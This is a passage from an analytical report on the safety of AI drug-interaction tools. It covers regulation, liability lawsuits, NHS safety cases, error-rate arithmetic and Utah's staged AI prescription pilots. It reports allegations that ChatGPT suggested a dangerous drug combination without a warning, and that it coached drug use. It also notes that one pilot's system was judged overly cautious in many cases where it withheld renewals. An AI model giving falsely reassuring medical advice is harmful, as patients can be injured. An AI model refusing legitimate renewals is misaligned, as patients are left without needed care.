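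In Great Britain, whether the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover a product also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by its labelling, instructions and promotional material. The regulations derive from older EU directives and have let the makers of much stand-alone software declare its conformity themselves. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Under its guidance, the UK regulator, the MHRA, does not accept a general statement that a product is not a medical device if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. A company that advertises a chatbot as giving personal medication advice could not avoid device law by putting a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. NHS organisations that adopt health software must also follow separate clinical safety standards.

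### What the AI companies' terms require

The main AI companies restrict medical use in their terms, but the restrictions mostly bind their customers. In its October 2025 usage policies, OpenAI prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some users thought this meant ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, but OpenAI said the model's behaviour had not changed. In its terms of use, OpenAI also tells people not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice.

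Anthropic's September 2025 policy classes medical guidance as a high-risk use. A business that offers such guidance to consumers through Anthropic's models must have a qualified professional review the content first and must disclose that it uses AI. Google's 2025 terms for developers who build on Gemini went further and ruled out clinical practice and medical advice.

Under these terms, a start-up could not use a pharmacy app built on one of the models to send patients unreviewed advice about their medicines. Yet the same patients can ask the companies' own chatbots the same question and get an answer that no professional has seen. The rules on professional involvement therefore protect least the people who have the least help in judging an answer. These rules are also private contracts, which the AI company can choose not to enforce.

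### Who may be liable

A patient injured because of a wrong explanation could sue the developer, the clinic or hospital that used the software, or the clinician who approved the text. In a negligence claim, the patient generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. In a product-liability claim, the patient argues that the product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning.

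A clinician who reviews an interaction message and sends it has adopted the advice, so "the AI wrote it" is a poor defence. The clinic may be liable for its employee's mistake and also for its own decisions, such as giving doctors too little time to check. A developer may argue that the professional's review was the real safeguard. That argument weakens as more evidence shows that professionals miss many errors, because the developer could then have foreseen the failure. Another California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

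The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose after using ChatGPT for advice about drugs, is suing OpenAI. According to the family's account in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, Nelson told the chatbot on 31 May 2025 that kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, had made him nauseous. It allegedly suggested the sedative Xanax without being asked about it and did not warn him that the combination could kill.

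According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the family sued in San Francisco on 12 May 2026 for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They also rely on a state law that prohibits AI from appearing to give a licensed professional's advice, and they want the court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products. OpenAI responded that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

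That last statement could help OpenAI argue that Nelson should not have relied on the answer, and a California court can reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault. It would help less against the failure-to-warn claim, because a reader would not learn from a general statement about medical care that Xanax and kratom are dangerous together.

A disclaimer helps least against the claim of defective design. The family alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss illicit drug use and began coaching Nelson only after a 2024 update. If they can prove this, they can argue that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI had already released one. The licensing claim appears to rest on AB 489, which California enacted more than four months after the events of 31 May, so it may support the request to restrict current products better than a claim about Nelson's death.

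Three other complaints against OpenAI also concern medical advice:

- Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lung, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.
- David Rosenthal alleges that it helped him choose medicines and doses before he was hospitalised with mental health problems, as CBS News reports in *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.
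- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that it designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures, and that she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

These reports describe allegations at the start of each case, and the plaintiffs still have to prove what answers they got from the chatbot and that those answers caused the harm. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, but the ruling was preliminary and the case did not concern medicines.

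Contract terms also have limits. A clinic's patients have usually not agreed to the developer's terms, so those terms mainly determine how the developer and the clinic divide the cost of a claim. Even a signed waiver may be unenforceable. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a patient had given up the right to sue a hospital for negligence. In the UK, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

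The EU has gone furthest with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and companies cannot exclude their liability to injured people by contract. In complex cases, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the injury if the claimant shows that this is likely and would face excessive difficulty in proving it. According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A medication chatbot that told a patient to take simvastatin with clarithromycin could therefore be defective even if every answer carried a disclaimer.

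## The safety case for and against release

Device law determines whether a regulator has to examine a drug-interaction tool before people use it. The company that releases the tool, and any hospital that adopts it, still have to decide whether it is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It sets out their reasons so that others can check them. The NHS in England has had standards for clinical risk management in health software since 2009, and they are a useful template for language models.

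### How the NHS standards work

The standard DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, GP practices and other organisations that deploy it. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains the assurance process.

The maker's team checks each function of the product for what could go wrong and how it could hurt a patient. They enter each hazard in a hazard log, along with its possible effects, the controls that make it less likely or less harmful, and the risk that remains. A safety case report then presents the argument that the product is safe to release.

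The organisation that wants to use the software receives these documents and assesses the risk again for its own setting. A company may have tested its interaction tool with pharmacists who had plenty of time and complete medicine lists. A hospital whose night pharmacist covers several wards cannot assume it would get the same results.

The maker and the deploying organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk. The officer oversees the safety work, judges whether the evidence shows the controls are adequate, and signs the safety case report. A small GP practice with nobody qualified can ask its local NHS bodies for help, but it remains responsible for the result. Signing by name gives the officer a reason to refuse a weak case, though the maker's officer usually works for the company that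 wants to sell the product.

### Scoring a hazard

The team scores each hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers information shared between care records, uses this matrix:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
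| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A risk scored 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the team must reduce it. A risk scored 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical, and a risk scored 2 only if the cost of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit. A risk scored 1 needs no action.

One patient's death counts as "major", and several deaths count as "catastrophic". False reassurance about a dangerous drug pair can kill a patient, so it is at least a major hazard. A major hazard scores 3 if its likelihood is medium or low, and 2 if its likelihood is very low. If the product could kill several people, the hazard scores at least 3 even when its likelihood is very low, which matters for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

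The scores are coarse. "Low" means the harm could occur but will not on the great majority of occasions, and the definition does not specify whether an occasion is one question or one year of use. An error that kills once in 10,000 questions would seem very unlikely for any single question, but a hospital that asks 10,000 questions a year should expect about one death annually. A good hazard log therefore gives an estimated number of events per year beside the score.

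### Current status of the standards

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of both standards, which date from 2018 and remain active. This means they have to consider the standards and need a good reason to depart from them. That duty is a little weaker than NHS guidance often suggests. NHS England's advice service for AI calls its guidance on the standards legally required, and the guide for GP practices calls compliance mandatory.

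Parliament has since strengthened the law behind such standards. In July 2025, a duty to comply with them replaced the duty to have regard to them, and since February 2026 the duty to comply can also cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards, but the powers do not yet apply to the 2018 versions.

NHS England has begun revising its standards, which it accepts do not adequately address the risks of AI. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, all of which wanted to keep mandatory requirements. The groups also identified AI governance as a gap and considered the present compliance checks too weak. The page for NHS England's deployment standard, *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a public consultation.

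Making a safety case for a language model is difficult partly because its answers vary and its supplier may replace it with a newer version. The safety case has to specify which version the developers tested and what happens when the model changes.

NHS England's main guidance on generative AI, from April 2025, concerns ambient scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into notes. It asks organisations to carry out the DCB0160 assessment, obtain the supplier's DCB0129 documents, and have clinicians check the notes. Clinician checking suits scribes better than interaction tools, because a doctor who has just seen the patient can compare the notes with what they remember, while a pharmacist who reads an unfamiliar interaction explanation has to find a reference first.

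The closest American equivalent is voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI. The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition is a group of health systems and technology companies. They recommend that hospitals set up a governance structure, test a tool on their own patients, monitor its quality, train staff, and report safety problems confidentially. They do not require a safety case from the maker, so an American hospital has to ask for much of the evidence that an NHS hospital should receive without asking.

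### A small safety case for a pharmacists' tool

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer its pharmacists' interaction questions. The top claim of the safety case might be that "the tool is acceptably safe for this hospital's pharmacists to use when they check the medicines of adult inpatients". This claim applies only in a setting where the pharmacist can open the patient's record, the software checks every answer against an interaction database, and the pharmacist contacts the prescriber before anyone changes treatment. The case would not cover children, patients at home, or doctors who use the tool without a pharmacist.

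The top claim depends on several narrower ones, and each needs its own evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Evidence that would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software identifies the right drugs | Tests with brand names, misspellings and invented names | It matches a misspelt name to a different real drug |
| Answers name the known serious interactions and recommend the right action | The hospital's own past questions, with answers that pharmacists agreed before seeing the model's | Correct warnings with the wrong action |
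| The tool admits when it has no information | Questions about new drugs and pairs with no database entry | It describes unstudied pairs as safe |
| Pharmacists catch enough of the remaining errors | A trial during normal shifts with errors planted in some answers | Most of the planted errors get through |
| The hospital would notice if the tool got worse | A rehearsal in which staff detect a deliberately faulty version and switch it off | The fault goes unnoticed for weeks |

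High accuracy on textbook questions would support only part of this argument. The top claim fails if any sub-claim it needs is false, however strong the evidence for the others. Developers may be tempted to focus on the accuracy test because it is the easiest to run. Evidence about pharmacists is harder to collect and more likely to be disappointing.

False reassurance would probably be the most important entry in the hazard log. In the worst likely case, a patient takes two drugs that should not be combined and dies. The team would list the ways this could happen and match each with a control.

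| Cause | Control | How the control could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software links a brand name to the wrong ingredient | Display the ingredient beside the brand name | The pharmacist does not read it |
| The question leaves out one of the patient's medicines | Load the medicine list from the record | The record omits drugs bought without a prescription |
| The database has no entry for the pair | Show a fixed message that no information is available | The pharmacist takes "no information" to mean "safe" |
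| The model's text contradicts the database entry | Block the answer and show the entry | The software catches contradictions but not omissions |
| The supplier updates the model | Repeat the tests before the new version goes live | The tests do not include the affected drugs |

Adding "this tool can make mistakes" to the list of controls would make it longer without removing any of these causes.

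### How many errors would get through

Suppose pharmacists ask the model 10,000 questions a year, and 500 of them involve a serious interaction. If the model misses 4% of those, it gives 20 falsely reassuring answers. These rates are invented, but a reviewer catch rate of 30% would be close to the result of Biro and colleagues' simulation, in which doctors dealt with about a third of the flawed drafts. The table shows the effect of different controls.

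| Control | Errors caught | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20 |
| Disclaimer that makes one reader in ten look up the answer | 1.8 | 18.2 |
| Reviewer who catches 30% | 6 | 14 |
| Database check that catches 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Database check and reviewer, if their errors are independent | 18.6 | 1.4 |
| Database check and reviewer, if the reviewer catches only errors that the database also catches | 18 | 2 |

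The disclaimer row assumes that looking up the answer also catches 90% of errors. A disclaimer is the weakest control because it leaves the wrong answer unchanged. It works only if the reader responds by checking the answer some other way, and does that well. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has a similar ranking, in which manufacturers should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and rely on information for the user last.

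It is tempting to combine the two stronger controls by multiplying their miss rates, which gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.4. The correct formula is

errors left = 20 × (1 − d) × (1 − r)

where d is the share of the model's errors that the database check catches and r is the share of the *remaining* errors that the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 30% of all errors may catch none of the two that are left. They may be left because the database has no entry for those pairs, and a pharmacist who consults the same database will find nothing either. A pharmacist may also look less carefully at an answer that has already passed a software check.

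Multiplying the two checks' miss rates assumes that they fail independently. If they don't, the result can underestimate the remaining errors by a larger factor when both checks are good. For example, if there were 20 errors a year and each check caught 90% of them, 0.2 errors a year would get past both checks if they failed independently, but two a year would if they always failed on the same questions. The team can learn how often the checks fail together only by running both on the same set of known errors.

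The 90% figure also has to be measured on errors the model actually makes. A developer might test the database check only on well-known interactions, all of which have entries. But a model is more likely to miss obscure interactions, and if five of its 20 errors involve drug pairs with no entry, the check can catch at most 15.

A missed interaction does not always injure the patient. If one in 100 missed serious interactions led to severe harm, a hospital with 14 misses a year would see such harm about once every seven years, and a hospital with two would see it about once every 50 years. Across 100 similar hospitals, the higher rate would mean 14 severe injuries a year and the lower rate would mean two. Even at the higher rate, most hospitals would see no severe harm in a given year, although the product would be injuring someone about once a month. This is a good reason for the maker to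 collect incident reports from every site.

False alarms belong in the hazard log too. If the model wrongly warned about 5% of the 9,500 questions without a serious interaction, it would produce 475 false alarms a year, roughly as many as its 480 correct warnings. Some could lead a doctor to stop a useful medicine, and all would take up time that pharmacists need to find the 20 dangerous answers.

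### Staged release in Utah

Utah officials have allowed a few companies' AI systems to handle prescriptions, with supervision that lightens as evidence accumulates. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow this. Utah waived the requirements for the pilots, and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

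The company Doctronic runs a pilot that renews existing prescriptions, and its system has to check for drug interactions each time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, clinicians review renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third, they check random samples. According to Healthesystems, the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers 1,000.

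In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. State officials refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the risk at the time, but the board's concern that the AI would authorise refills without clinical oversight applies mainly to the later phases. Officials can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety targets.

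Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor disagreed, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is the weaker evidence because second opinions could only raise it. A second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had rejected, so the process could not catch mistaken approvals. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged information that the AI had gathered. The state has started an independent review, which could resolve some of these doubts.

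Doctors considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it did not recommend renewal, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune it to approve more renewals. That might help patients who need their medicines, but it would also make wrong approvals more likely. The company would need new evidence for the changed system, because the results from the first 250 patients came from a more cautious version.

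The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, after about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had classed the disagreements between its system and the doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

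Utah officials considered making access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Without that record, a system may have to rely on what patients remember to mention.

A separate pilot, run by Legion, renews some psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% of its first 250 decisions to match the judgment of doctors, who review them before the prescription goes out. For the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards, the requirement is more than 99%. Doctronic's 91% is well below both thresholds, although the two pilots may measure agreement differently.

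In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the company's plan:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients after that, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
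- In the last stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a human.

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI prescribes only medicines applied to the skin, and the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. These medicines cause few interactions, so a successful acne pilot would reveal little about how well AI handles a patient taking simvastatin, clarithromycin and colchicine.

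The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also prohibits Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Nolla therefore has a financial reason to prevent errors as well as warn about them.

### What a run of clean cases can show

Staged release limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt. It also produces evidence from real patients, but the early stages are too small to rule out rare errors.

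If a system makes a serious error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
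| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 500 cases contain no serious error, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or 60 serious errors in 10,000 cases. It could also be far lower. A developer would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 30%, finding no errors in 500 cases is consistent with a true error rate of about 2%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. Several renewals for one patient provide less information than the same number for different patients.

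Random samples are even less likely to reveal a rare error. If a system makes one serious error in a month and a doctor reviews 10% of cases, the sample has a 10% chance of including it. With ten errors, the sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Nolla's plan to review every side effect and escalation helps, but false reassurance may not lead to either until the patient is seriously ill. A developer can look for rare errors more efficiently by testing the system on thousands of difficult cases before release, and use the pilot to find problems that nobody thought to test for.

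### Whether to release a research model

A research model such as ExDDI can help a laboratory choose which drug pairs to test. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 100 interactions, if the drugs were unfamiliar to the model, ExDDI would flag 259 pairs, and 64 of those would interact. A laboratory that tested 259 pairs at random would expect to find about 26 interactions. A public release also lets other researchers find the model's faults, as the published examples from ExDDI did.

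The same model would miss 36 of the 100 interactions. Whether that matters depends on what the laboratory would have done without the model. If it could afford only 259 tests, the model would help it find 38 more interactions. If it had planned to test all 1,000 pairs and used the model to save money, it would miss 36 interactions that full testing would have found. The argument for release would fail if there were evidence that drug companies were cancelling safety tests because the model predicted no interaction.

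The other objection is that a research model may reach patients. A programmer could put it behind a simple web page, leave out the ethics statement, and show patients a fluent paragraph about their medicines. The developers could answer this objection by giving access only to named laboratories, or by showing that the model works only with chemical structures, which few patients would know how to enter. It would be much stronger against a model that accepted drug names.

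On balance, there is a good case for releasing such a model to researchers, provided they use the interactions it predicts to decide what to test and do not treat a prediction of no interaction as a test result.

### Whether to release a clinician's tool

Clinicians already miss interactions, so a tool that makes some errors may still prevent more errors than it causes. Pharmacists using a model found more drug-related problems, and clinicians using one at Penda Health made fewer errors. However, a later trial at Penda did not establish that patients did better.

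Delay therefore carries a risk too. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists now miss 40 of the 500 serious interactions each year, and would miss 14 with the tool. Each month of further testing would then leave undetected about two interactions that the tool would have caught. If the pharmacists now miss only ten a year, however, introducing the tool would add four. The hospital cannot tell which situation it is in unless it measures its present error rate, so a safety case that covers only the tool's errors cannot show whether the tool would reduce the number of missed interactions.

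Pharmacists using the tool should be compared with pharmacists using an ordinary interaction database, because that is what they have now. A tool that beats an unaided pharmacist may add nothing beyond what a free database lookup provides. The best evidence for release would be a randomised trial in which pharmacists with the tool missed fewer serious interactions than pharmacists with the database alone. The trial would need to take place during normal working hours, with the tool giving a plausible share of wrong answers. If the pharmacists with the tool missed more interactions, the case for release would fail, even if the model scored higher than they did on an exam.

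Opponents of release can also argue that the tool's remaining errors are harder to catch than a pharmacist's. A tired pharmacist may forget an interaction that a colleague remembers. If the tool omits one, it may do so for every patient taking those drugs at every hospital that uses it, and a reviewer will see nothing on the screen to question. This argument is much weaker if the software checks every pair on the patient's medicine list against a database, including pairs that neither the pharmacist nor the model mentions. It is stronger for new drugs that have few entries in the database.

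Releasing the tool in stages seems reasonable for established drugs if it shows the database entry and leaves the decision to a pharmacist. The evidence does not support release if the model's text replaces the entry or if the hospital relies on pharmacists to find most of the errors.

### Whether a public chatbot should answer

Public chatbots already answer questions about drug interactions, so the practical choice is whether they should continue and with what controls. The main argument for letting them continue is that they help people who have no clinician to ask. If chatbots refused to answer, some of these people could take the drugs without checking.

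The argument against release starts with the number of users. Each week, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health. If one in 100 of them asked about a drug interaction, and the rates in the hospital example applied, 150,000 of the questions would involve a serious interaction and the model would miss 6,000 of these each week. A database check that caught 90% of the missed interactions would leave 600. No pharmacist would review the answers, and some people would leave out an important medicine when they asked.

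Whether releasing the chatbot does more good than harm depends heavily on what its users would have done without it. Suppose 2% of people make a dangerous decision after asking a pharmacist, 6% after asking the chatbot, and 20% after searching the web. The chatbot would then lower the risk for people who would have searched and raise it for people who would have asked a pharmacist. It would do more harm than good only if more than about 78% of its users (14/18) would otherwise have asked a pharmacist. If the chatbot's rate were 15%, that threshold would fall to about 28% (5/18).

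No study has measured these three rates for drug interactions. A trial could give people realistic medicine lists, randomly assign them to use a chatbot, search the web or phone a pharmacist, and record which medicines they decide to take. If chatbot users did worse than web searchers, the access argument would fail, because easy access to bad advice doesn't help patients. If they did better even when their question left out an important medicine, the argument against release would lose its main support. Given the Oxford trial, developers should not assume the result would be good.

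Some controls are worth adding whatever such a trial finds, including a database lookup, a question about the person's other medicines, and advice to contact a pharmacist before combining drugs with a serious interaction. A company that has not added them has a weak argument that people must accept the remaining risk to have access, because it could reduce the risk without reducing access.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

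A safety case goes out of date when the model, the database or the users change. NHS England expects organisations to keep a log of safety incidents throughout a product's life, reassess risks as they appear, and report incidents to the manufacturer and through national systems. Relying on incident reports is not enough for an interaction tool, because few people will trace muscle damage or a bleed back to the tool's reassuring answer.

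The hospital therefore has to look for errors in answers that caused no complaint. If 14 falsely reassuring answers remain among about 9,500 reassuring ones, a random sample of 500 would contain none of them nearly half the time. A more efficient check would be to run every reassuring answer through a second interaction database and have a pharmacist examine the disagreements. The hospital could also plant a few known errors each month, with controls to keep them from reaching patients, and measure how many its pharmacists catch.

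The safety case should state in advance what would make the hospital stop using the tool. The hospital might switch off the model's written answers after one confirmed case in which an answer denied an interaction that the database lists as life-threatening. The software check should have made that impossible, so the answers would stay off until someone found the cause. The hospital could return to full review if pharmacists began catching a smaller share of errors, or if the model was updated without testing. Someone on duty needs the authority to make these decisions without waiting for a committee or the supplier.

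Withdrawing the tool is also risky. Pharmacists who have used it for two years may be slower with the old database, and a sudden shutdown during a busy shift could cause errors. The hospital needs to keep the database available and have staff practise using it. It also needs a record of each question, answer and model version, so that staff can find the patients affected by a fault and check whether they are still taking the drugs.

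These measures work only if the developer controls the product. A company can correct a chatbot on its own servers within hours, but it may have no way to contact people who have already acted on an answer. A research group cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. It can publish a warning and a corrected version, but the old copies will keep producing the same errors. The group therefore has to consider misuse outside the laboratory before release.
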